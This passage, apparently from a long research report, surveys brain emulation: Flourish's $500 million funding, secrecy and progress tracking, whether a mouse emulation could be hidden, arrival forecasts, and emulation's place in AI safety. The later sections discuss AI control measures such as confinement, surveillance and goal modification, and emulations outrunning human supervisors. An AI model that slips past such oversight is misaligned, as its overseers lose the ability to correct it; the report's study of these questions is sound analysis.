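Flourish, which Thomas Reardon and Rob Williams founded in 2025, has received the most money, though it isn't trying to copy a brain. Reardon led the creation of Internet Explorer at Microsoft, then earned a doctorate in neuroscience and cofounded CTRL-labs, which made a wristband that turns nerve signals into computer commands. Meta bought CTRL-labs in 2019 for somewhere between $500 million and $1 billion. Williams is a former Amazon executive.

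Few people had heard of Flourish before the spring of 2026. On 30 April, Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that the company was negotiating with investors, citing people who weren't authorised to speak publicly. Flourish's X account dates only from May. WIRED published a long report on the company and its finances on 4 June. Deutscher (2026) summarises that report in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, writing that Flourish had raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with about a fifth of the money coming from Amazon founder Bezos. The other investors include Lux Capital, where Reardon is a venture partner; Catalio, a healthcare fund; and GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company.

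bb.lv's *Владелец 219-миллиардного состояния Безос создает искусственный мозг* (2026), a Latvian news site's account of the same WIRED report, adds that Bezos agreed to his first $50 million after a short presentation on Zoom. He later doubled his stake, and told the founders he would provide more if they asked.

The presentation described Flourish as a "neuro-AI" company working on energy efficiency and continuous learning. Its planned product, Cortex AI, is supposed to match the human brain's computing ability, learning ability and energy efficiency. Reardon told WIRED that the aim was a synthetic AI brain that would run on 50 watts or less. A human brain uses about 20 watts.

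Deutscher reports that Flourish plans to start with its own neuroscience laboratory, equipped with electron microscopes. One of the first subjects will be cortical columns, groups of neurons stacked through the layers of the cortex. Some neuroscientists think the cortex repeats much the same circuit for vision, touch, language and everything else. If they are right, understanding what one column does could reveal a general method of learning that a programmer could write down. Flourish calls this the brain's "core algorithm" and reportedly hopes for a breakthrough within five years.

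### Why Cortex AI would not be an emulation

Some coverage obscures the difference between copying the brain and learning principles from it. The full headline of Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) includes "Trying To Copy The Brain", although the article describes a search for principles. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* explains more clearly that Flourish wants to turn what it learns from brain maps, such as how sparsely neurons are connected, into new algorithms and designs for AI models.

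Cortex AI could therefore fully succeed without containing any connections copied from an animal. It would be brain-inspired AI, with nobody's memories or personality. If Flourish fails, that will be only weak evidence that emulation is impossible, because the company might have been unable to work out the principle from the data.

Jonas and Kording failed at that step with the 6502 chip, and Flourish will have much less complete data about something far more complicated. Tech Times also points out that there may be no single core algorithm to find. But Flourish doesn't need to explain the whole brain. One good idea about how to learn new things without overwriting old ones could be very valuable to AI developers.

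### What the 50-watt target means

Flourish says a server-grade graphics processor uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain. If a brain runs on 20 watts, the processor uses about 600. Getting down to 50 watts would be a 12-fold reduction, which fits the company's stated hope of cutting power use more than tenfold.

But the wattage means little unless we know what the machine can do. A phone can already run a small language model on a few watts. The difficult part of Flourish's promise is reaching human-level ability at such low power, and the company has published no test of ability.

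Estimates of the brain's advantage in energy efficiency also vary widely, because people compare different things. The Next Web puts the gap in the thousands. Alex Ksendzovsky, a neurosurgeon who cofounded The Biological Computing Co., told Fortune (2026) that the brain is "billions of times more efficient" than silicon. Flourish's 30-fold figure compares the power draw of one processor with that of one brain. Comparing the brain with a whole data centre, or comparing the energy needed for a particular task, would give a very different figure.

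### What Flourish has shown

Flourish has disclosed its founders, investors, valuation and goals, but no technical results. Before the funding round closed, The Next Web noted that the company had no working model, benchmark or product to show. According to bb.lv, Flourish said in June that it had no results to present yet but hoped to unveil several models soon.

i-SCOOP reports that Flourish has built a prototype that learns continuously, using a form of memory inspired by the hippocampus. This doesn't contradict the other reports, since a prototype can exist without any outsider having tested it. Flourish is also reportedly talking to a chipmaker about a processor that could run its model on consumer devices, which suggests that it expects to sell something well before it finds a core algorithm.

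i-SCOOP puts the staff at about two dozen people by the end of March 2026. On that figure, the company raised around $20 million per employee, though it has presumably hired more since. It would take very little hiring of this kind to make the 2025 headcount out of date, if people who study brains in order to design AI belong in the wider group.

Flourish seems to have released no paper, benchmark or demonstration by December 2026, which isn't surprising for a company that is barely a year old and has only just funded its laboratory. Its $2.5 billion valuation therefore reflects confidence in the founders and the size of the market, and doesn't give outsiders evidence that the science works.

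### Where the money goes

Other companies are selling ideas from neuroscience rather than copies of brains. The Biological Computing Co. has raised $25 million, according to Fortune. Its founders put information into dishes of living neurons, measure the responses and model them mathematically, hoping to improve AI. EBRAINS's *Brain-Tech in action* reports that SpiNNcloud, a German company that builds computers around a chip developed in the Human Brain Project, won €10 million in European funding in 2025.

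Flourish's $500 million would pay for Schons's $100 million mouse map five times over, or only once if the first map costs as much as less optimistic estimates suggest. Investors have reason to prefer Flourish because an efficient AI model could earn money within a few years, while a mouse connectome would mostly benefit other researchers. Mapping may therefore continue to depend on governments and donors, as Stanford's model of human brain activity does.

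The two kinds of work still overlap. Flourish will use electron microscopes to study real circuits. It could release maps that help people build emulations, but it has not publicly committed to doing so. Alphabet has an interest in both, since Google's researchers give away brain maps and Alphabet's venture capital arm has invested in a company that hopes to profit from studying them.

### The latest disclosures

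The date of an organisation's latest disclosure is a poor measure of its openness. Google's latest disclosure is a dataset that other scientists can analyse, while Flourish's consists of statements to journalists.

| Organisation | Main aim | Latest dated disclosure | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute | Understand the brain's cells and circuits | Procedure for expanding a whole mouse brain, June 2026 | A whole mouse connectome |
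| Janelia | Map and study nervous systems | Male fly connectome, September 2026 | Molecular detail for most synapses |
| FlyWire consortium | Map the female fly's brain | Finished map, 2024 | Gap junctions and most molecular detail |
| Sun Yat-sen University | Run very large brain models | CerebroSim paper, 2026 | Measured connections between individual neurons |
| Google | Map brains with AI | Preliminary zebrafish dataset, September 2026 | The fully proofread zebrafish map |
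| E11 Bio | Make mouse connectomes routine | Podcast interview, October 2025 | A map of a whole mouse brain |
| Carboncopies | Promote research on emulation | Analysis of Eon's fly, 2026 | – |
| Eon Systems | Emulate a mouse, then a human | Technical post on the fly, March 2026 | The code linking brain to body, and any mouse results |
| Flourish | Find the brain's algorithms and build efficient AI | Funding and plans, June 2026 | A model, benchmark or technical paper |

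## Why is progress hard to track, and how much could be hidden?

Progress on brain emulation is hard for outsiders to track, partly because some groups keep results private, but more because there is no agreed measure of how much closer a result brings an emulation. Most of the important work is public, and specialists still disagree about how much progress it represents.

### Public results that nobody can rank

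There is no accepted figure for how close OpenWorm is to a real worm. Secrecy can't explain this, because the project has published all its code and data since 2011. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field has no standard criteria for evaluating models. To compare the existing ones, they rated each from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. No model scored highly on all ten, and some dimensions were absent from every model.

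To rank models from ratings like these, someone has to decide how much each dimension matters. Suppose model A scores 3 for the share of neurons it includes and 0 for its body, while model B scores 1 and 3. If both dimensions count equally, B ranks higher, by 4 points to 3. If the share of neurons counts double, A ranks higher, by 6 to 5. Shiu's fly model and BAAIWorm differ in roughly this way, since the fly model has most of the neurons and no body, while BAAIWorm has a body but fewer than half of the neurons.

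Success is harder to judge in brain emulation than in AI, where researchers can evaluate a program by what it does. As the Carboncopies Foundation points out, a program that gets through a maze efficiently has succeeded whatever happens inside it, but an emulation also has to match the animal's internal activity. Checking that requires recordings, which don't exist for most of any mammal's brain. The foundation says that researchers haven't yet agreed on a full set of success criteria, and it is developing a public test called the Brain Emulation Challenge.

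More openness would settle only some disputes. Even if Eon Systems released the code that links its fly's brain to its body, researchers would probably still disagree about whether to call it an upload.

Secrecy is the bigger problem with a few private companies. Nobody outside Flourish, for example, can tell whether it has made any scientific progress, and a better measure wouldn't help until outsiders had something to apply it to.

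### How results stay private

A company can protect a new method as a trade secret or with a patent. The law protects a trade secret only while the company keeps it confidential, so the company has a reason to publish nothing about it. A patent requires a public description of the invention, but patent offices usually don't publish applications until 18 months after filing, so a recording method in a patent application filed in December 2025 might not appear in a public database until June 2027. An American applicant who doesn't want patents abroad can keep the application confidential for even longer, until the patent office grants the patent.

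Some startups don't announce that they exist, which investors call "stealth mode". Flourish was little known until journalists reported on its fundraising. Even well-known projects often keep their budgets private, as Eon and Stanford's Digital Brain Project do.

Companies can also release only part of their work. Eon Systems published the code for its fly's brain model but not the code that connects it to the body, and it may have a more important unpublished result. On an undated version of its website, which may be a draft, Eon claims to have scanned 1.81 cubic millimetres of mouse brain finely enough to show synapses, and that this is 47% of the neural tissue anyone has scanned. The percentage is correct if the only other tissue counted is the two well-known samples of mouse and human cortex (1.81 ÷ (1.81 + 1 + 1.05) = 47%). But that total would leave out many smaller samples and anything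 other groups had scanned privately. Eon doesn't appear to have released the images, so outsiders can't check their quality or find out whether the company has traced the neurons in them.

Large AI companies could also be using brain research privately, and they have become less open about how they build their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the computing power used in training. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing resources, and how people use their models.

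Part of that fall comes from changes to the index between the two editions. The team changed the indicators, made several of them harder to satisfy and added new companies. Other evidence of a decline doesn't depend on the scoring. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. The developer AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

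The index scores each company on its flagship model, so it reveals little about unreleased models. A company could also get a high score while running an unannounced project on brain maps. The index is good evidence that AI companies are willing to withhold technical details, but it isn't evidence that any of them is hiding work on emulation.

### Reasons for secrecy and reasons to share

The most obvious reason for secrecy is money. If Flourish found a general principle of learning in the brain, its competitors could start using it as soon as they read about it. Sarma and colleagues add that AI laboratories may not want to reveal how much of their research is now done by AI, because they worry about competitors, regulators and their reputations.

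Others worry about misuse. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum point out in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2020) that open-source code lets anyone in the world work on general machine intelligence, which makes such work harder to regulate. A further danger of emulation is that anyone who obtained an emulated person's files could run copies without that person's consent. This risk is a good reason to protect a finished human emulation, but a much weaker reason to withhold images of a mouse's cortex.

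So far, most of the field has shared its data and tools. The main connectomes of worms and flies are public, as are the MICrONS data, the ZAPBench recordings and the most widely used simulators. Zanichelli and colleagues also published their data, along with a calculator for estimating the cost of an emulation project. Even MICrONS, which had funding from an intelligence research agency, published its results in a special issue of *Nature*. The programme's former manager, quoted in Lab Manager, compared the work to the Human Genome Project.

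Progress has depended on this openness. Eon built its fly from parts that other groups had published. A secretive company can download such parts without giving anything back, so sharing makes private projects cheaper too. But if it keeps its own data private, it loses volunteer proofreaders and has fewer outsiders to catch its mistakes.

### Could someone have emulated a mouse without anyone noticing?

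A private group would need to image a whole mouse brain, trace its neurons, find out how they behave and run the resulting model. Running the model is probably the easiest part to hide, because a simple version would fit on a handful of processors. The other three steps are much larger undertakings.

| Requirement | Rough amount | How easily could a group hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Microscopes | 20 electron microscopes for five years | With difficulty, unless it built its own |
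| Storage | 500 petabytes, or about 4 if 128-fold compression works | Fairly easily, in a rented data centre |
| Proofreaders | 240–740 people for five years, with the newest software | With difficulty |
| Functional data | Recordings far beyond the 1.4% of neurons anyone has managed at once | Only by also hiding a major new method |

**Microscopes.** The figures for microscopes and uncompressed storage come from Wellcome's 2023 estimate, as reported by Schons. Few companies make the fastest electron microscopes, so an order for 20 would probably attract attention. A group could avoid this by building its own. Eon claims on its website that its custom-built microscopes can scan one cubic millimetre a month. At that rate, scanning a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take almost 42 years, but nine sets of these microscopes could finish in under five. To scan the rest of a mouse brain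 between December 2026 and its target of March 2028, Eon would have to work about 33 times faster than it claims it can.

Wellcome's older estimate was that proofreading a mouse brain would take 100,000 person-years, or 20,000 people working for five years, which no private group could hide. PATHFINDER's claimed 84-fold improvement would reduce that to about 1,200 person-years. Schons gives a speed of 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If that is one person's output using the software, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years. Over five years, the two lower estimates would require about 240 and 740 people.

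Many of them could be contractors who corrected shapes on a screen without knowing who the customer was. The specialists would be harder to hide. The Allen Institute says its connectomics team combines experts in electron microscopy, neuroscience, computer science, mechanical engineering and programme management. If fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, colleagues would probably notice when several dozen of them stopped publishing and joined the same employer.

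A human brain would take far more people. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates a peak workforce of 1,500 to 4,000 for making the equipment and processing the tissue, about as many people as work in one large factory.

Google released PATHFINDER in May 2025, so a group that started then would have had only 19 months by December 2026. To finish five years of imaging in that time, it would need about 63 electron microscopes instead of 20, and about three times as many proofreaders. A group that started earlier would have had to invent its own tool like PATHFINDER.

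The lack of functional data is the best reason to doubt that a secret mouse emulation exists. A group could buy more microscopes and hire more proofreaders, but it couldn't buy a way to record most of a mouse's neurons, because none is known to exist. The group could try to infer each neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules instead, but researchers haven't yet shown that they can do this reliably even in a fly. It would also have to test the result against living mice, with no accepted standard for success.

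### What half a billion dollars could buy

Flourish's $500 million would cover only 2 to 6% of the older cost estimate for mapping a mouse brain, but it exceeds all the newer estimates.

A map is only part of an emulation, however. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a Glance* estimates that emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Mapping a mouse brain would cost about as much by optimistic estimates, but a mouse has 70 million neurons and would cost a good deal more to emulate. Half a billion dollars might therefore pay for a mouse map if the new methods work as hoped, but it probably wouldn't pay for a mouse emulation.

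There is also no evidence that Flourish, which is looking for principles to use in AI, has spent its money this way.

A secret mouse emulation looks very unlikely as of December 2026. A secret map of a whole mouse brain is also unlikely, though less so, because making one would mostly take money, equipment and labour. Unpublished images of a few cubic millimetres of brain tissue, or a better tracing program kept secret, would not be surprising. A learning algorithm based on brain data would be the easiest to hide, because a small team could test it on ordinary computers and its employer could sell the resulting AI without revealing where the idea came from.

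### What happened when researchers counted AGI projects

Two surveys of artificial general intelligence (AGI) projects, which treat brain emulation as a kind of AGI, show how much outsiders can miss when they count projects. The four largest projects in the 2020 survey were Blue Brain, the Human Brain Project, DeepMind and OpenAI.

Baum (2017) made the first such count in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. He searched the web, the field's main journal and conference papers, and earlier technical surveys, and found 45 active projects in 30 countries. Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the count in 2020. They also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey. They found 72 projects in 37 countries.

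The real increase over the three years was only about 3%, although the two surveys' original counts suggest 60%. Fitzgerald and colleagues used their new methods to recount the projects active in 2017 and found 70, so the first survey had found fewer than two thirds of the projects now known to have existed.

The 25 extra projects are not an estimate of how many were secret, because the wider search found some that had been public all along. The recount also included any project with evidence that it was working in 2017, so others could have been active then but visible only later.

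Both surveys used only public information. The 2020 survey counted a project as active if it had posted any visible update, such as a paper or a blog post, in the previous three years. The update didn't have to show technical progress, because Fitzgerald and colleagues recognised that a project might do its research privately. They would still miss any project whose existence was secret, so they describe their count of 72 as a lower bound.

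They searched mainly in English, so they may have missed projects described only in other languages. They also left out deep-learning projects, which train large artificial neural networks, unless the project explicitly said it was trying to build AGI. A company could have been doing relevant work without using the term.

Counts can also be too high. Under the three-year rule, a project that closed in 2019 still counted as active in 2020. Fitzgerald and colleagues found many projects that claimed to be working on AGI but showed no other sign of it, and listed them separately. A survey of emulation projects would need a similar list, since it is easy to put "brain emulation" on a website.

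### Signs an outsider could watch for

Sarma and colleagues warn that outsiders who rely on indirect signs will judge an AI laboratory's progress much less reliably than the laboratory itself can. They recommend combining several imperfect indicators, which could also work for brain emulation.

**Hiring** would probably be the earliest sign. A company that advertised for specialists in tissue preparation, electron microscopy and neuron tracing at the same time would almost certainly be planning to map brains. An advertisement for only one of these specialties would be much weaker evidence, because chip makers also employ electron microscopists. Even a team with all these skills might only want to study a small circuit, as Flourish plans to do with cortical columns.

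**Equipment orders** are harder to fake because the machines are expensive, but the same machines have many uses. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes how Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome, plans to use similar high-speed imaging across biology. A laboratory that buys such a microscope may therefore want to image other organs, such as kidneys, rather than brains.

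**Patents** can reveal technical details that a company hasn't published elsewhere. But they appear late, and a company can patent a method it never uses or hasn't made work at a useful scale. Some companies also file patents mainly to impress investors or block competitors.

Grants often reveal the most, because applicants have to explain what they want to do. Wellcome's website describes a request from the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge for £15.2 million of equipment, including the UK's first multi-beam electron microscope. The plans include mapping parts of a mouse's brain. *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*, a UKRI grant, has no abstract in the British government's register of research grants. According to a standard note on the page, the usual reason is that the application didn't require one, though an abstract may also be missing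 because it contained sensitive information. The missing abstract is weak evidence of secrecy, since the same page has a technical summary of the project.

Several signs are more convincing than one only if they have separate causes. The Cambridge laboratory's request would lead to a grant record, then an order for a microscope, and probably an advertisement for someone to run it. Because all three would come from the same project, an outsider who counted them separately would overestimate the evidence.

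## When might it arrive, and would it matter for AI safety?

Published estimates for the first human brain emulation run from the late 2040s to about 2125. Most forecasters expect some other form of human-level AI well before then, so emulation would probably come too late to make the arrival of powerful AI safer, even if it were the safer technology.

### Where the dates come from

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom extrapolated the growth of computing power to estimate when the hardware for a human brain emulation would be available, not when the emulation itself would exist. They estimated that supercomputers could simulate a human brain using spiking neurons (level 4 of their eleven) by 2019, and using neurons with detailed electrical behaviour (level 5) by 2033. The first date was about three years early, since Frontier, an American supercomputer, reached the required 10¹⁸ operations per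 second in 2022. The second looks early too, because at recent rates of growth a fast enough machine would arrive around 2040. Frontier didn't lead to an emulation, because nobody had the data needed to build one.

Sarma and colleagues credit the roadmap with a median forecast of 2064, but the number matches a later model by one of its authors, described by Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times and counts how often each result comes up. Sandberg generated 100,000 possible futures, and for each one he drew:

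- the level of detail an emulation needs, centred on detailed electrophysiology
- a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion
- a growth curve for computing power that eventually levels off
- a start date for serious scanning research within the next 30 years, a further decade or so to finish the scanner, and a much less certain time for the neuroscience

Emulation arrives when the slowest of the three technologies is ready:

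T_emulation = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

For example, if the hardware is ready in 2048, the scanner in 2039 and the neuroscience in 2061, emulation arrives in 2061. Among the futures in which emulation arrived, half had it by 2064, and the middle half fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% had it before 2040. In 20% of the futures, computers never became powerful enough. When Sandberg used a different record of past computing costs, the median moved only to 2059, but the share of futures without adequate computers rose to 51%.

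Sandberg warned readers to take the results with "a great deal of salt", since most of the inputs were his own guesses. His guess about scanning now looks too optimistic. Scanning was the last technology to arrive in only 8% of his simulated futures, compared with 56% for hardware, but the main obstacle today is missing data. More realistic scanning times would probably give a later median arrival date.

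Forecasts can also be too early because, as Alstott (2014) points out in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, most consider only a fraction of the technologies that emulation depends on. If emulation needs three technologies, and each has an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2060, the chance that all three are ready by then is 12.5%. Progress in one technology often helps another, so the actual reduction is smaller, but a forecast based on computing power alone doesn't account for it at all. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) considers four technologies to assess whether emulation is plausible by 2063. It names tiny probes that could record neurons inside a living brain as one of the two greatest uncertainties, and such probes still don't exist.

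Recent forecasts begin with small animals. In *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, Collins (2018) thought an insect emulation could be achieved by 2038. Schons was more optimistic in 2026, estimating that an accurate model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a larval zebrafish's, would take three to eight years and cost around $100 million.

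If that works, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which could delay human emulation until the late 2090s. His human budget also depends on cheaper mapping, because it is below his $100 billion estimate for the first human connectome.

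The Allen Institute gives the same three to eight years for the fly and the fish, and says a human emulation is "likely a few decades away". This isn't independent support for Schons's dates, because the institute's article is about the report he led, which institute scientist Anton Arkhipov co-authored.

### What 312 neuroscientists think

For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed a much larger group between August and October 2024. They emailed people who had published on the physical basis of memory and people listed in the abstracts of a large computational and systems neuroscience conference.

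| | Memory specialists | Conference neuroscientists |
|---|---|---|
| Working email addresses | 273 | 3,830 |
| Responses | 33 (12.1%) | 279 (7.3%) |
| Finished the survey | 25 | 205 |
| Payment offered | $75 | $20 |

Most of the questions were about whether the brain stores long-term memories in its structure. If it stores them in ongoing electrical activity instead, a scan of a dead brain would miss them. Of the participants, 70.5% agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in which neurons connect and how strongly, rather than molecular details. Only 45.6% agreed that someone could in principle read a specific memory, such as the route through a maze, from a complete snapshot of a brain's structure and molecules, and 32.1% disagreed.

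They disagreed on how detailed the snapshot would have to be. A majority thought that reading a memory would, in at least some cases, require knowing the types and locations of individual biomolecules. This is consistent with the 70.5% result if those molecules, such as the receptors at a synapse, are what make a connection strong or weak. It also suggests that many neuroscientists wouldn't expect to be able to read memories from a wiring diagram without molecular labels.

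The researchers then asked about a brain preserved under ideal conditions with aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes the tissue chemically before storing it at a very low temperature. The median participant gave a 41% chance that such a brain would hold enough information to decode at least some memories. The answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few participants may hold a view near the median. The median chance that someone could in theory build an emulation from the preserved brain was 40% with only general data on the species' neurons, and 62% if researchers had also recorded the same animal's brain cells.

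Participants also gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each species. These are the median answers:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The human dates are less precise than they look because participants had to pick from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125, then to 2150, 2200 and "never". An answer of 2125 could mean any year from about 2110 to 2137.

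With response rates this low, the people who replied may not be typical. However, the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it shouldn't have attracted emulation enthusiasts. The researchers have a stake in the subject. Kendziorra works for a foundation devoted to biostasis, the preservation of people after death, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book arguing for brain preservation. But an advocate would be unlikely to choose a date as late as 2125. A bigger weakness is that nobody is an expert on the 22nd century, and some participants described their own views on memory as "wild speculation".

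The median neuroscientist expects a worm emulation in 2045, at least a decade after Schons expects a fly or a fish. Part of the difference comes from the definitions. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked about a copy that behaves indistinguishably from the original individual, memories included. Schons forecasts generic models, built from many animals or people, that don't preserve anyone's personality. The neuroscientists' date of 2125 is therefore more relevant to a person who wants to be copied than Schons's late 2040s.

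### Compared with other human-level AI

In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues collected forecasts of when AGI would arrive. The earliest forecasts, including some from leaders of AI laboratories, were for one to four years away. Prediction markets and models based on computing power centred on the 2030s.

The latest dates come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. Their median forecast for the full automation of labour was 2116.

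| Forecast | What would arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Some AI laboratory leaders | AGI | 2027–2030 |
| Prediction markets and computing-based models | AGI | 2030s |
| AI researchers, median | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 |
| Schons | Generic human emulation | Late 2040s, possibly 20–50 years later |
| Sandberg, median | Human emulation, if it is feasible | 2064 |
| AI researchers, median | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
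| Neuroscientists, median | Emulation of a particular human | 2125 |

Emulation would arrive first only if AI followed one of the slower forecasts and emulation one of the fastest. The 2116 date doesn't change this, because it is for replacing human workers in every job, which the first emulation wouldn't do either.

No single one of these dates deserves much trust. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasters have almost no track record, because few of their predictions have come due, and the same is true of emulation. The expected order, with AI before emulation, is more reliable than the dates, because AI developers already have systems that do a wide range of intellectual work, while emulation researchers have yet to produce an accepted emulation of a worm.

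### How much could AI speed up the work?

AI could make emulation arrive sooner. It already helps trace neurons, and tools such as PATHFINDER could remove most human proofreading. Better AI could also write simulation software, fit parameters and choose the most informative next experiment. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes some approaches to automating emulation research as promising.

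Faster software can't shorten the time microscopes need to image a brain. Wellcome estimated in 2023 that mapping a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years, including about five years of imaging with 20 electron microscopes. If AI eliminated all the other work, the project would still take about five years, making it at most about 3.4 times faster.

A rich enough project could buy 100 microscopes and finish imaging in one year instead of five. Money helps less when steps must happen in order. Preservatives and stains take time to soak into tissue, and a researcher who wants to know how synapses change over a month has to wait a month. If each attempt at a mouse emulation takes four months to prepare, scan and test, and the team learns from each failure what to measure next, three attempts would take a year, however many laboratories were available. A team that discovers too late that it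 should have labelled another protein may also need a new brain, because scanning destroys the old one.

Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply across dozens of steps that depend on one another, especially when chemistry and physics limit how fast those steps can go. The best counterargument is that AI could make some experiments unnecessary, for instance by learning to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, although it would first have to learn this from experiments.

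Even a large speed-up might not make emulation arrive before human-level AI. An AI that could run most of an emulation project would probably be close to human-level already, so emulation would come second, perhaps by only a year or two. Emulation could still come first if governments stopped other AI development before that point, kept it stopped for long enough, and let emulation research continue. They might not want to allow that research if they were worried about machine intelligence in general.

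### The safety case for copying people

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act on the goals and values that people intend. Zanichelli and colleagues mention one motive for emulation, which is that AI with a brain-like architecture might be easier to align. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered three possible advantages of emulation over other AI: emulations would inherit human motives, people would better understand what emulations could do, and the transition to machine intelligence might be slower.

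Emulation is attractive for AI safety because a copy of a person's brain would come with that person's values. Suppose a company wants someone to check the work of thousands of AI systems and knows one extremely careful and honest researcher. It could copy her and have the copies do the checking, without anyone having to write down her values or train a machine to imitate them.

Schons started working on emulation largely because of this hope, but he is now less sure of it because AI is developing so quickly. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, which is a problem for the plan because a model assembled from many people's data would not be the researcher whom others have known for twenty years. Such a model might still have broadly human motives.

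Human motives don't guarantee good behaviour, either. People who seem trustworthy sometimes abuse power when they get it, and no human has ever had the power to make a thousand copies of themselves. A supporter of emulation could reply that people have long experience of judging one another's characters, and that emulations could watch each other. Watching each other would help less if the emulations were all copies of one person, because they would share the same weaknesses.

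### Altered, coerced or too fast

An imperfect copy might not keep the original's values. Drugs that act on neuromodulators can change a person's mood and judgement while leaving the brain's wiring largely intact, so a small error in the simulated chemistry might change a copy in the same way. Errors in the learning rules could change a copy gradually after it had passed its first tests.

Operators could limit the drift by restarting the copy from the same saved state every morning. It would then have no memory of the day before, which would make it poorly suited to projects longer than a day. Restarting wouldn't correct errors present from the beginning, and if the copy is conscious, ending it every evening might be a serious wrong.

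Someone could also alter a copy on purpose. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* discusses a scenario with confinement, surveillance and goal modification, all of which are standard in existing or foreseeable approaches to AI safety. Applied to an emulated person, they would look like imprisonment, spying and brainwashing. The operator of an emulation therefore has to choose between using controls that may abuse a person and trusting a copy that nobody can be certain is accurate.

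Consent would help, and a volunteer could agree in advance to certain controls and a fixed period of work. The law could also give emulations rights. Neither measure would protect a stolen copy. In their 2013 paper *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg argued that the danger depends heavily on computer security. They thought emulation looked comparatively safe if owners can protect their machines, but more likely to destabilise international politics if thieves can easily take over computing power.

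Emulations might also run too fast for human supervisors to follow. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation would live through almost three years every day. The first emulations would probably be much slower, since the Fudan simulation of 86 billion simple neurons ran about 120 times slower than a brain. Operators could also impose a speed limit, but competitors would have a reason to break it.

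Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. In Sandberg's 2014 Monte Carlo model, when hardware was the last technology to arrive, $1 million could pay for at most one emulation, and work on smaller animals would have given society plenty of warning. When neuroscience came last, computers had often been powerful enough for years, and in extreme cases $1 million could pay for billions of emulations as soon as the first one worked. Sandberg wasn't sure how seriously to take those extreme cases. But if missing data is the main obstacle, as it now seems to be, a sudden arrival is more likely than his original percentages suggest.

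### Two transitions instead of one

Bostrom also pointed out that emulation wouldn't remove the need to deal with other AI. Emulated researchers, or their competitors, would probably go on to build it, so humanity would face two dangerous transitions. If *e* is the chance that the emulation transition ends in catastrophe and *a* is the chance that the later AI transition does, the total risk is

1 − (1 − *e*) × (1 − *a*)

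Suppose going straight to AI carries a 20% risk and emulation carries a 10% risk of its own. Emulation is then worth having first only if it reduces the later AI risk from 20% to below about 11%. These percentages are invented to illustrate that emulation has to make the AI transition much safer to justify the extra step. Bostrom thought emulation would probably make the later transition less risky, but that its effect on total risk was very unclear. He considered the emulation-first route attractive only to someone quite pessimistic about people's ability to manage AI without it.

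Work on emulation might also produce brain-inspired AI, which Bostrom calls "neuromorphic", before it produces an emulation. Researchers who map and record brains could discover a principle that AI developers can use without being able to copy a whole brain. The resulting AI would have some of the brain's abilities but not necessarily human values, and Bostrom thought it might be more dangerous than either an emulation or an AI designed from scratch. Flourish is looking for such principles, and any laboratory that publishes a brain map could be helping a company like it.

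The risk is real but may be small. Most recent advances in AI have come from engineering, mathematics and larger computers, with little help from neuroscience. Jonas and Kording's study of the 6502 chip also suggests that it is hard to extract the principles of how a system works, even from complete data. If so, publishing a fly or mouse connectome probably wouldn't bring human-level AI forward by much.

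### Cheaper, rougher copies

A faithful emulation could also be too expensive for routine safety work. It would need 4,500 to 9,000 large processors, based on the 2025 report's memory estimates. If each costs $3 an hour to rent, running one emulated person at human speed would cost $13,500 to $27,000 an hour, about 70 to 135 times as much as a living expert paid $200 an hour. Computing should get cheaper, but that would also make other AI cheaper.

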